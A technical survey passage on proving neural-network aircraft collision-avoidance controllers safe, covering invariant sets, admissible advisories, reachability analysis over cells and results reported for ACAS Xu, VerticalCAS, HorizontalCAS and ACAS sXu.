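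*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) gives a closer case, in which an airplane flies north towards a balloon. If the airplane starts far enough to the east, to the west, above or below, it passes the balloon on that side. Every starting position on the edges of a large enough rectangle therefore leads to a safe miss, and the points where the airplane draws level with the balloon form a loop around it. If these points depend continuously on the starting position, shrinking the rectangle to a single point also shrinks the loop to a point, and the loop must sweep across the balloon as it shrinks. Some starting position therefore leads to a collision.

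The argument depends on the airplane being unable to stop. Lamport contrasts the airplane with a car approaching a tree. The car's driver can slow down smoothly and stop in time, so the driver may take very long to choose a side but never hits the tree. In the altitude model, τ decreases whatever the controller does, so the airplane cannot stop.

The altitude model avoids a collision by switching abruptly at h = 0, but Lamport argues that no physical device can do this. If a device's behaviour depends continuously on what it measures, some inputs will leave it unable to make a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time. In a digital controller this could happen where a continuous sensor signal is converted to a number. The model, like the proofs for real networks, assumes that the controller always settles on one advisory by the end of each second. This seems reasonable, because Lamport notes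 that in a well-designed circuit the chance of indecision falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a little extra time makes it negligible. The assumption is separate from sensor errors, which a model can include by giving the controller a slightly wrong h.

### The four combinations

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Robust at every input | "Always climb", if no encounter starts above h = 425 | "Always clear of conflict" |
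| Not robust at some inputs | The plain rule, and the rule with a pocket at −310 to −290 | The rule with a pocket at −110 to −90 |

The top left entry needs a restriction on the starts, because no controller can be both safe and robust everywhere over the full range. If h is at most 425 ft at the start, "always climb" lowers it to −100 ft or less, which is just enough. This would be a good controller if something else, such as air traffic control, could guarantee that the intruder never started higher than that, but collision-avoidance systems exist for when such guarantees fail.

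Real networks fall in the bottom row. The networks of Irfan and colleagues belong in the left column, at least for the one pair of speeds used in the proof (186 ft/s for the ownship and 142 ft/s for the intruder). The ACAS Xu networks belong in the right column. They fail robustness tests at some points, and Bak and Tran found starting states from which they lead to an NMAC even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

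## Why a wrong or unstable decision need not cause a collision

In the altitude model, a small region of wrong advice caused collisions in one place but not in another. The outcome depends on where each advisory takes the aircraft and whether they can still avoid each other from there.

### An argument by induction

Let K be a set of encounter states. An advisory is admissible at a state s if every possible state one second later is in K:

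$$A(s) = \{\,a : f(s,a,w) \in K \ \text{ for all } w \in W\,\}$$

Now suppose that every allowed encounter starts in K, that K contains no NMAC, and that the network gives an admissible advisory at every state in K:

$$S_0 \subseteq K, \qquad K \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad N(s) \in A(s)\ \text{ for all } s \in K$$

No encounter reaches an NMAC if it starts in K and the network's advisory is admissible at every state in K. If the state at second t is in K, the admissible advisory keeps the state at second t + 1 in K whatever the disturbance. By induction, the state never leaves K, and K contains no NMAC. We call such a K an invariant set. The argument works for encounters of any length. To cover the moments between decisions as well, we can require an admissible advisory to keep the aircraft apart during the whole second.

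The only requirement on the network is that its advisory N(s) belong to the admissible set A(s). The network may switch freely between climb and descend where both are admissible. If only one advisory is admissible throughout a region, the network must give that advisory everywhere in it, so meeting the requirement also makes the network locally robust inside that region.

### The same altitude, one second later

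In the altitude model, the ownship can gain 25 ft of separation per second and needs 100 ft when τ reaches zero. We can therefore let K be the set of all states with |h| + 25τ ≥ 100. This is the largest set that works, because a collision is unavoidable from every state outside K.

Suppose the intruder is 12.5 ft above the ownship. The table gives the largest final separation still possible after each advisory.

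| Advisory at h = 12.5 ft | h one second later | Best final separation, 5 s left | Best final separation, 4 s left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 37.5 ft | 137.5 ft | 112.5 ft |
| Clear of conflict | 12.5 ft | 112.5 ft | 87.5 ft |
| Climb | −12.5 ft | 112.5 ft | 87.5 ft |

With 5 seconds left, "climb", "descend" and "clear of conflict" are all admissible. A network that advises "descend" at 12.5 ft and "climb" at 12.4 ft fails a robustness test, but neither advisory causes a collision. With 4 seconds left, only "descend" is admissible, and the same change in advisory leads to a collision, although the robustness test gives the same result as before.

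With 5 or more seconds left, every advisory is admissible at every altitude, because 4 seconds are enough to escape from anywhere. The controller could choose its first 17 advisories at random and still avoid a collision if it got the last four right. Even then, its choice at each second matters only in bands of h that add up to 100 ft. These bands make up about 1% of the states between −1,000 and 1,000 ft over the 21 seconds. A real aircraft needs time to start climbing, so its critical period begins earlier.

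### When a flip does no harm

The simplest case is a flip between two admissible advisories. This is harmless until one of them is no longer in A(s), usually because too little time remains. An advisory can also become inadmissible if the aircraft climbs or descends more slowly. If the ownship could climb or descend at only 20 ft per second, "climb" would already be inadmissible at h = 12.5 ft with 5 seconds left.

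An advisory can be admissible because the margin is large. At h = 500 ft with 10 seconds left, even ten climbs in a row leave 250 ft between the aircraft, so no choice of advisories leads to a collision. The margin depends on how we assume the intruder moves. If it could descend at 25 ft per second while the ownship climbed, the same ten climbs would end in a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer computed such a margin for HorizontalCAS by varying where the intruder could start. The networks avoided every NMAC if the intruder started outside a circle extending 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it. With a circle extending only 10,000 ft ahead, an NMAC became reachable in their analysis. The controller could therefore ignore an intruder outside the larger circle, which might be useful when another intruder needs a response first.

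A later decision can also correct an error, but not if the controller repeats the error until no time is left. This happens with the pocket between −110 and −90 ft, where an encounter that starts at h = 0 receives the wrong advisory nine times. The plain rule would have produced a final separation of 525 ft, and each wrong advisory reduces that by 50 ft. After eight errors the ownship could still end 125 ft away, so all eight were admissible. The ninth comes with one second left and reduces the final separation to 75 ft.

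Repair can also fail because the pilot responds late. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a three-second delay in VerticalCAS, many NMACs became reachable. The system might advise a descent while the pilot, still following an older advisory, climbed past the intruder's altitude. The system would then reverse its advice, and the same thing could happen again. Preventing the system from reversing more than once removed these NMACs.

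Finally, the aircraft may never reach the state where the flip occurs. Under the plain rule, every encounter that starts 21 seconds out has at least 425 ft of separation with 4 seconds left, so the advice at h = 12.5 ft at that moment is irrelevant and we can leave that state out of K. But if sensors first detect an intruder with 4 seconds left, an encounter can start in that state. Julian and Kochenderfer allow for late arrivals by adding new encounters at the edge of the sensing region at every step.

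### From the condition to open-loop checks

The condition N(s) ∈ A(s) involves one state and one evaluation of the network, so a verification tool can check it without following any flight path. K and A(s) already account for the aircraft's motion. For each advisory, the tool searches K for a state where the network gives that advisory even though it is inadmissible. If it finds none for any advisory, the induction proves closed-loop safety.

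*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) tries this approach on a version of VerticalCAS with nine networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. The paper defines a safe region for each advisory, containing the intruder positions that the ownship avoids if it follows that advisory for the rest of the encounter. Because this definition ignores later corrections, the paper also defines a larger "safeable" region. An advisory is safeable if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, the strongest reversal or strengthening can still prevent an NMAC. The network passes if it never gives an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one exists.

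Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so Julian and colleagues replaced the curved edges of these regions with straight segments that slightly enlarged the area to search. This cannot exclude an unsafeable advisory from the search, but it can produce false counterexamples. Reluplex answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples. In two thirds of them, the network advised "clear of conflict".

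Many of the other counterexamples were at the boundary between a climb and a descent. The region where "climb" is unsafeable and the region where "descend" is unsafeable meet at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. The network would have to switch between "climb" and "descend" exactly at that point to pass. The altitude model has such a point at h = 0 with 4 seconds left. If the network instead advises "climb" at h = 0.4 ft, the best possible final separation is 99.6 ft, which counts as an NMAC. Julian and colleagues considered this requirement too strict for any network and proposed leaving out states where only one advisory is safeable. They had not yet tested whether this would remove the false counterexamples.

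The altitude model shows why leaving states out of K can help. If we remove from K the states with |h| < 10 ft and 4 seconds left, then with 5 seconds left "descend" becomes admissible from h = −15 ft upwards and "climb" from 15 ft downwards. Every altitude still has at least one admissible advisory. The network has to decide a second earlier, but it can place its boundary anywhere in a 30 ft band instead of at an exact altitude.

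### Checking only the critical states

If every advisory is admissible at a state, a verifier need not evaluate the network there. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, used this to reduce the number of states they had to check. In their simplified game, two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speeds, and both choose a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the ownship but can accelerate only three quarters as hard. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the ownship.

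Genin and colleagues call a state critical if the ownship can still escape, but only if it chooses a suitable action now. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes by relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict. Only 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. They then used a general-purpose logic solver to check whether the network's acceleration stayed within safe limits throughout each critical cube.

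The solver proved the network safe in only 21,400 critical cubes, about 12% of the total, and over 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. Yet only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube. Most encounters therefore never tested the decisions that the network was likely to get wrong, so a low collision rate in simulation would have been little evidence that those decisions were safe. The 9.9% depends on how the encounters were sampled, and an intruder that deliberately steered towards critical states could reach them more often.

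### VerSAILLE

Both studies constructed their conditions specifically for collision avoidance. VerSAILLE, a method Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, derives the condition from an existing safety proof. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions a controller may take in each state but leaves the choice among them open. In their cruise-control example, the car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop in time. The invariant set contains the states in which the distance to the car in front is positive and at least v²/(2B), where v is the closing speed and B is the maximum braking deceleration.

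Someone first has to prove that every controller obeying the envelope is safe for all time. Teuber and colleagues use differential dynamic logic for this, with a proof assistant that checks each step. Existing software then turns the envelope into a formula ζ_c that says which actions are permitted in each state. With ζ_s as the formula for the invariant set, the question for the network is whether any input satisfies

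$$\zeta_s \wedge \neg\,\zeta_c.$$

Such an input would be a state in the invariant set where the network's output violates the envelope. If a sound tool proves that no such state exists, the original proof already covers the network. Teuber and colleagues prove this by the same induction as above, and the guarantee has no time limit.

The formulas for aircraft contain curved boundaries and many alternatives. Listing every combination could have produced up to 39 trillion cases for one of the networks. A second algorithm, Mosaic, reduces this to about 19,000 queries by grouping cases that share an input region. It approximates the curves with straight lines, then checks each apparent counterexample against the original formula and discards the false ones. This check was essential for the "do not climb" network described below, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples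 that would have prevented a proof.

### Results for the vertical system

Teuber and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS networks of the same size as those of Julian and colleagues. They took the envelope from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), which studied the original ACAS X tables. Their analysis covers intruders in level flight within 8,000 ft of the ownship's altitude, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s in either direction, and τ from 6 to 40 seconds. Each previous advisory has its own network, and the analysis includes all of them except the one for clear of conflict.

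| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours to first counterexample | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
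| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more when the network reverses the advisory to a strengthened descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, which leads to an NMAC six seconds later. Five of the six published examples with a level intruder are reversals. Julian and colleagues had found the same weakness with their own method. Of their 138 counterexamples after a climb advisory, excluding "clear of conflict", 117 were this reversal.

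The two "safe" results are limited in scope. Teuber and colleagues did not check whether the networks give "clear of conflict" at the wrong time. In the earlier study by Julian and colleagues, this advisory accounted for more counterexamples after "do not climb" and "do not descend" than all other advisories combined. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders also found NMACs for both networks.

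We cannot use the number of counterexample regions to compare how unsafe the other six networks are. Within each region the network reduces to a single linear formula, so the count depends on how its ReLUs divide the input space, and one large region could be worse than many small ones. But the method lists every region where the envelope fails, and developers can use that list for retraining. In the cruise-control example, the first network gave unsafe advice at about 3% of inputs. After two more rounds of training focused on those inputs, Teuber and colleagues could prove the network safe everywhere except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over.

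### Where the invariant set comes from

All this requires choosing an invariant set before analysing the network. A safe network can fail the check if the set is unsuitable, as the history of the envelope for VerticalCAS illustrates. The first theorem by Jeannin and colleagues requires every advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. The designers of ACAS X told them this was too restrictive. Early in an encounter, the system often gives a mild advisory such as "do not climb", which may keep the aircraft safe for only a few seconds, and strengthens it later if necessary. The designers therefore regarded many of the counterexamples to this requirement as false alarms.

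In the altitude model, the same requirement would forbid "clear of conflict" at h = 0 with 21 seconds left, although the ownship still has plenty of time to climb or descend.

Jeannin and colleagues responded by defining safeable advisories, the idea that Julian and colleagues later applied to networks. Jeannin's group proved that no NMAC occurs as long as every advisory is safeable, but not that a safeable advisory is always available. If a table or network passes the check throughout the invariant set, a safeable advisory is always available there, because the one it gives is safeable.

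VerSAILLE's results for VerticalCAS rely on the first, stricter theorem. A counterexample therefore shows that the network violated the envelope, but not necessarily that the aircraft would collide. A later advisory might correct the error, or normal encounters might never reach that state. The published examples do end in an NMAC, but we can't assume that every one of the roughly 114,000 regions would lead to a collision. The results also don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe, because that proof covers smaller networks, encounters that begin at the edge of the sensing region, and tighter limits on acceleration.

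In principle, every safe system has a suitable invariant set K. One such set consists of all the states that the network and aircraft can reach from the allowed starts. It contains the starts, and it contains no NMAC because the system is safe. Every advisory the network gives in this set leads to another reachable state, so every such advisory is admissible. A failed check may therefore mean only that we chose the wrong K.

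A smaller K can be easier or harder to satisfy, because it leaves fewer states to check but makes some advisories inadmissible at the states that remain. Removing a few states near h = 0 from the altitude model widened the range of positions where the network's boundary could lie. Removing every state with |h| < 100 ft at all times would exclude many safe starts and forbid the ownship from crossing the intruder's altitude even with 20 seconds left.

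For simple motion, we can find K by working backwards from the NMAC, as in the altitude model, or take it from a published proof. When neither is practical, we can use the network to compute, cell by cell, an over-approximation of the states the aircraft can reach. If that set stops growing and contains no NMAC, it is an invariant set.

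## How reachability analysis proves that no collision can occur

A network can fail a check against an invariant set and still be safe. *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks* (Julian, 2020) therefore adds a second method, which starts from the encounters that can occur and computes, second by second, where the network's advice can take them. Inadmissible advice then matters only if an encounter can reach a state where the network gives it.

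There are infinitely many possible encounters, so simulation can cover only a sample of them. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues note that if the chance of an NMAC were one in a billion, estimating it reliably would take billions of simulated encounters. Reachability analysis instead tracks whole sets of states forward in time.

### Moving cells forward

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small boxes called cells. In VerticalCAS, a cell covers a range of relative altitudes, a range of ownship vertical speeds and one second of τ. The analysis then has five steps:

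1. Collect all the cells in which an encounter can start. Call this set R₀.
2. For each cell c in the current set, find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell. Call these advisories A_c.
3. For each of those advisories, compute a region F(c, a) that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later, from any point in the cell.
4. Form the next set from all the cells that overlap at least one of these regions.
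5. Repeat from step 2 until the set contains an NMAC cell or stops changing.

In symbols, the set after t + 1 seconds is

$$R_{t+1} = \{\,c' : c' \cap F(c,a) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for some } c \in R_t \text{ and } a \in A_c\,\}.$$

Step 2 requires a verification tool, which checks each advisory in each cell. Sampling a few inputs from each cell can miss an advisory, although it is simpler, and a single missed advisory can invalidate the proof because a real encounter might follow it. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) compared the two approaches on a standard toy problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the problem into 341,523 cells and tried 100 random inputs in each. Sampling missed one advisory that the verification tool ReluVal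 found. ReluVal was also faster, taking 73 seconds, compared with 173 seconds for sampling and about 16 hours for Reluplex, another verification tool.

Step 3 uses the equations of motion. Write v for the ownship's vertical speed and u for its vertical acceleration during the coming second. If the intruder flies level, then

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}u, \qquad v' = v + u.$$

The largest possible h′ comes from the largest h in the cell and the smallest v and u, and the other limits follow in the same way. But separate limits on h′ and v′ would also allow impossible pairs, such as the altitude that results from a hard climb together with the speed that results from a gentle one. Julian and Kochenderfer exclude many of these pairs by also limiting 2h′ + v′, which equals 2h − v and so does not depend on the acceleration. These limits cut two corners off the region of allowed pairs.

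### A safe system with cells of two sizes

The altitude model from the earlier sections is simple enough to analyse this way by hand. Its plain rule says to climb if h is at most 0 and to descend otherwise. With 21 seconds to go, following this rule always produces a final separation of at least 525 ft.

Suppose we divide h into cells 20 ft wide, with one cell from −10 to 10. The decision boundary lies inside this middle cell, so the analysis allows either advisory from any point in it. In one second, a climb moves the cell to between −35 and −15, and a descent moves it to between 15 and 35. Neither range overlaps the middle cell, so no encounter can be in it after one second. After two seconds its neighbours are empty as well, and the gap keeps growing by one cell on each side every second. After 21 seconds, the nearest reachable cells start 410 ft from the intruder's altitude. This proves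 the system safe, though with a smaller separation than the true 525 ft.

With cells 30 ft wide, the middle cell runs from −15 to 15. A climb shifts this range to between −40 and −10, which overlaps the middle cell. The cell therefore stays reachable at every step, and when τ reaches zero it counts as an NMAC. No real encounter stays in the middle cell this way, because it would have to climb at h = 15, where the controller advises a descent, and then jump from −10 back to 15. The analysis allows the jump because it records only which cells are reachable, not where in a cell an encounter is.

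Julian and Kochenderfer had the same problem in the car example, where some cells led back to themselves although the car was moving. They kept splitting such cells until none was in its own next set. Splitting every cell would require much more computation, because halving the width in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. They therefore used small cells near the NMAC region and larger ones elsewhere.

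The middle cell also shows how the analysis handles regions where a network is not locally robust. If the advice changes somewhere in a cell, A_c contains two or more advisories, and the analysis follows all of them, whether the change is a boundary that the controller needs or an error left over from training.

### What "safe" and "unsafe" mean

The method's approximations only add states. If an encounter's true state at second t lies in a cell c of R_t, the encounter receives an advisory a in A_c, so its next state lies in F(c, a) and therefore in R_{t+1}. By induction, the computed sets contain every state that an encounter can reach, so if they contain no NMAC, no encounter can lead to one.

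Once the set stops changing, the induction covers all future time, because every later step would produce the same set. This final set is invariant, and it is computed from the network instead of chosen in advance. The sets may not converge, in which case Julian and Kochenderfer suggest looking for a repeating cycle of sets, but all their collision-avoidance analyses converged.

If an NMAC cell appears, the published algorithm returns "Unsafe", which means only that the method did not prove safety. The chain of cells leading to the NMAC may combine pieces of different encounters, like the jump from −10 to 15 above, into a path that no aircraft could fly. Showing that the system is unsafe requires finding an actual path to an NMAC. If the path is false, a finer grid may remove it and allow the method to prove safety.

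### VerticalCAS

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, covering relative altitudes up to 3,000 ft and ownship vertical speeds up to 2,500 ft per minute in either direction. The nine networks and nine advisories required 52.5 million ReluVal queries, which could run on one processor in about five and a half hours.

They first assumed that the pilot responds to each climb or descent advisory with exactly the average acceleration from the decision process behind the table. Under "clear of conflict", the ownship could accelerate at up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. They then widened all these limits by δ, increasing δ until an NMAC cell became reachable.

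| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Smallest separation once the set stops changing (ft) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | safe |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | safe |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | safe |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | safe |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | safe |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | safe |
| 6 | 12 | – | not proved |

The separation has to hold after τ = 0 too. With δ = 0, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after that moment.

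At δ = 5, the proof holds with a margin of only 1 ft, but it covers a wide range of pilot behaviour. Acceleration in an ordinary climb can be anywhere from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², compared with 8.33 to 16.2 ft/s² in the decision process. The only ownship limit still tighter than in the decision process is the one for "clear of conflict", which is 8 ft/s² instead of 10.7. The proof also requires the intruder to fly level, whereas the decision process allows it to accelerate.

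At δ = 6, an encounter might really reach an NMAC, or smaller cells might prove that none does. The step from δ = 5 to δ = 6 therefore does not show where VerticalCAS becomes dangerous.

### HorizontalCAS

Turning is harder to analyse than climbing, because the state describes the intruder's position relative to the ownship's nose. When the ownship turns, the whole picture rotates. An aircraft with speed v that turns at a constant rate ω for one second flies along an arc and ends up at

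$$x' = v\,\frac{\sin \omega}{\omega}, \qquad y' = v\,\frac{1-\cos \omega}{\omega},$$

where x points along its original heading and y to the side. The analysis bounds each term in the equations of motion separately, which produces a box that may be much larger than the true set of next states. Range and bearing made the boxes larger still, so Julian and Kochenderfer used networks that take the intruder's x and y coordinates instead.

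The grid had 74.1 million cells, each covering one degree of relative heading. Checking five advisories in 40 networks for every cell took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. With δ = 0, the proof guarantees a horizontal separation of at least 1,046 ft when vertical separation is lost. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds later.

δ = 0 is a strict assumption here. The ownship turns at exactly the prescribed rate and flies straight under "clear of conflict", and the intruder does not turn at all. A slight increase in δ was enough to make an NMAC cell reachable.

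The relative heading shows one way the approximation can grow. If both aircraft fly exactly straight, it stays constant, so an encounter that starts in a one-degree range stays in that range. With δ = 0.1, each aircraft may turn by up to 0.1 degrees per second, so the relative heading can shift by up to 0.2 degrees either way each second. Some headings can then cross into the cells on both sides, and the analysis treats the whole of those cells as reachable. Under "clear of conflict", a one-degree range grows to 21 degrees in ten seconds, although the actual headings could have spread over only 5. A δ of 0.01 would also produce 21 degrees. This growth may account for part of the lost margin, but we can't tell how much of the rest reflects a real risk.

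Julian and Kochenderfer suggest either using smaller cells or training a network with more margin. They took the second approach by lowering the penalty for alerts in the decision process, which enlarged the regions where the system advises a turn. Networks trained on the resulting table avoided every NMAC with δ = 0.2 degrees per second, but they also alerted more often.

The method also failed when the two aircraft had the same speed, because the over-approximation included intruder positions closer than the intruder could really reach. Smaller cells might help in that case, but not against an intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship.

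### The proof for networks with adversarial inputs

Neither of these proofs came with a measurement of local robustness. Irfan and colleagues did both analyses in one study of their ACAS sXu networks. They found some adversarial inputs for every network, then adapted Julian and Kochenderfer's code to analyse the closed loop, with the ownship at 186 ft/s, the intruder at 142 ft/s and δ = 0.

An encounter could start 100 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, with the intruder at any horizontal position and heading, even directly above or below the ownship. The intruder could also appear later, at the edge of the sensing range. Because the countdown starts at 100 seconds, the proof never uses the five networks for τ = 101, which the robustness measurement also left out.

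The first grid had 6.86 million cells, with 136 intervals along the ownship's heading, 140 across it and 360 for the relative heading, and the result was inconclusive. Irfan and colleagues then increased the first two numbers to 334 and 288, for a total of 34.6 million cells, again with the smallest cells near the NMAC region. With this grid and the same networks and flight assumptions, no NMAC cell was reachable, and the aircraft were at least 1,000 ft apart when they lost vertical separation. The finer grid took about four hours per network on average, compared with three for the coarse one.

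Irfan and colleagues also analysed the lookup table the networks had learned from, taking the advisory at each input from the nearest table entry. They repeated both analyses with larger values of δ, and with a second set of starting conditions in which vertical separation is already lost and the intruder appears at the maximum horizontal range. The table below gives the smallest separation each analysis could guarantee, in feet. A value under 500 ft means the analysis did not prove safety.

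| δ (°/s) | Network, all starts | Lookup table, all starts | Network, equal altitude | Lookup table, equal altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,600.5 | 2,756.1 |
| 0.1 | 818.9 | 410 | 2,545.3 | 1,788.9 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 | 2,438.2 | 1,777.8 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 992.5 | 540.8 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922.0 | 485.4 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820.1 | 459.6 |

The equal-altitude starts are easier because the intruder always begins about 36,700 ft away, which gives the network time to respond before the aircraft are close. An intruder that starts above or below may already be near the ownship horizontally.

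In every case where the analysis proves the table safe, it also proves the networks safe, and in three cases it succeeds only for the networks. The networks may not actually keep the aircraft further apart, because each reported separation is a guaranteed minimum and the true minimum could be much higher. For example, the table might keep the aircraft 1,200 ft apart where the analysis can guarantee only 781 ft. The table's advice changes abruptly halfway between grid points, which may put several advisories in a cell more often than the networks' smoother boundaries do, and this alone could lower the table's guaranteed minimum. Irfan and colleagues conclude only that replacing the table with networks does not seem to have made the system less safe.

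Irfan and colleagues describe a strong turn as 3 degrees per second, but the rate is 3.5 degrees per second, plus or minus δ, in both their model and the one for HorizontalCAS. If the proofs used these published values, an ownship that turns at exactly 3 degrees per second is outside the model unless δ is at least 0.5. At 186 ft/s, its turning circle has a radius of about 3,550 ft, compared with 3,050 ft at 3.5 degrees per second. Only the last row of the table above covers such an aircraft. The networks still have a guaranteed separation of 820 ft there, but only for encounters that start at equal altitude.

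### Whether the proof covers the inputs that failed

Irfan and colleagues conclude that the networks are not always locally robust but that their closed-loop behaviour prevents collisions. The robustness and safety findings are based on different inputs.

The robustness measurement used boxes in all five input dimensions, with ownship speeds from 100 to 472 ft/s and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof used one speed for each aircraft, so it covers only one of the 72 speed pairs in the lookup table (6 ownship speeds and 12 intruder speeds) and none of the speeds in between. Irfan and colleagues did not report the speeds at which they found adversarial inputs, so the proof may not apply to any of those inputs.

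The paper also doesn't make clear whether both sections use the same networks. It describes five inputs in the robustness section but three in the closed-loop section, "because the speed dimensions are assumed to be constant". This probably means that the researchers used the same networks and held two inputs fixed. If they had trained separate networks for the proof, the two results would describe different controllers.

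On the natural reading, a limited version of the claim still holds at 186 and 142 ft/s, where the networks are safe for every starting position and heading in the analysis. As in the altitude model, the networks can be safe only if their advice depends on where the intruder is, so they must have decision boundaries at these speeds and must fail a local robustness test near them.

The proof also covers errors at these two speeds, including those that the robustness measurement missed, because the closed-loop analysis considered every advisory in every reachable cell. Under the proof's assumptions, any adversarial input at these speeds is either unreachable or cannot lead to a collision. The same is true for the network that scored only 67.03% for robustness.

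The result does not show that the adversarial inputs are harmless in general. We have no reason to assume the chosen speeds are typical, and they probably make the case easier because the intruder is slower than the ownship. The intruder is faster in many of the other 71 pairs, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety for HorizontalCAS even at equal speeds.

Irfan and colleagues note that the same method could be applied to other pairs. At four hours for each of 50 networks, one pair takes about 200 hours of computing, so all 72 would take about 14,400 hours if the same grid were fine enough. Speeds between the table's values would still be unchecked. Checking them would require each cell to cover a range of speeds, which multiplies the number of cells and makes every step less precise. For example, if a cell covers a 20 ft/s range of intruder speeds, the intruder's position after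 one second is uncertain by an extra 20 ft.

### Later work

Irfan and colleagues named varying speeds as a task for future research, but the later studies of these controllers have taken other directions.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed five of the larger ACAS Xu networks, those for τ = 0. They defined ten encounters on a collision course, with both aircraft at the same altitude and constant speeds, and allowed the starting position to vary by, for example, 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. The controller made a decision every two seconds. Two verification tools proved all ten encounters safe.

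The main advance was that the tools describe sets of states with "star sets" instead of boxes. Star sets can be tilted and have corners cut off, so they can represent two quantities changing together, which reduces over-approximation. In the seven of the ten encounters where the intruder approaches from the side, an earlier method based on intervals could verify only 75% of the starting area. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that their ten encounters are not meant to cover the whole state space. They also note that the ACAS sXu study used smaller networks and a different state space, so their proofs neither extend nor check that study's results.

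Bak and Tran considered a wide range of speeds, but their unsafe result is for the ACAS Xu networks, so it does not contradict the proof for ACAS sXu. It is still a good reason not to assume that a network safe at one pair of speeds is safe at others. A year later, Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, proposed a set of closed-loop encounters as test problems for verification tools. They used random simulations to find the encounters closest to the limit of safety.

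Two studies from August 2026 still restrict how the aircraft move. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) keeps the ownship's speed constant in the horizontal system and the intruder's vertical speed at zero in the vertical one. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) keep both aircraft at constant speed for HorizontalCAS. They report that the open-source version sets both speeds to 200 ft/s, whereas the 2019 proof used 200 and 185 ft/s. If their description is right, that proof does not apply to the version they studied. The method failed when the two speeds were equal, as they are in that version.

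Christensen and colleagues' "Safety Net" pairs a network with a small lookup table that stores every grid state where the network gives the wrong advisory. The networks are correct for at least 97% of the grid states, and with the stored corrections the combined system matches the original table at all of them. The match does not extend to inputs between the grid points, and the work does not try to prove anything about the closed loop. Even a perfect copy would be only as safe as the original table, and for ACAS sXu the reachability analysis could not prove that table safe for all starting states once the turn rates were allowed to vary by 0.1 degrees per second.

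## Networks that pass component checks and still collide

The ACAS sXu study showed, for one pair of speeds, that a network can fail robustness tests and still keep aircraft apart. Conversely, the ACAS Xu networks can turn one aircraft into the path of another, even though researchers have proved several of their open-loop properties.

### Ten open-loop properties

In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the ACAS Xu networks. The list below is based on a summary by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

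| No. | Networks (previous advisory, τ) | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | intruder at least 55,948 ft away and much slower than the ownship | clear-of-conflict score of at most 1,500 |
| 2 | any turn, any τ | as in 1 | clear of conflict does not have the worst score |
| 3 | all but three | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, flying towards the ownship | not clear of conflict |
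| 4 | all but three | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, flying the same way but slower | not clear of conflict |
| 5 | clear of conflict, 0 s | intruder 250 to 500 ft away, passing on the left | strong right |
| 6 | clear of conflict, 0 s | intruder at least 12,000 ft away and well off the nose | clear of conflict |
| 7 | clear of conflict, 100 s | any | no strong turn |
| 8 | weak left, 100 s | intruder behind and to the right | weak left or clear of conflict |
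| 9 | weak right, 5 s | intruder 2,000 to 7,000 ft ahead, passing on the right | strong left |
| 10 | strong left, 20 s | intruder at least 36,000 ft away and moving away | clear of conflict |

Katz and colleagues proved properties 3, 4 and 5 for the networks each property covers. Only property 8 failed, after an eleven-hour search. They also proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" in certain regions where the intruder is far away.

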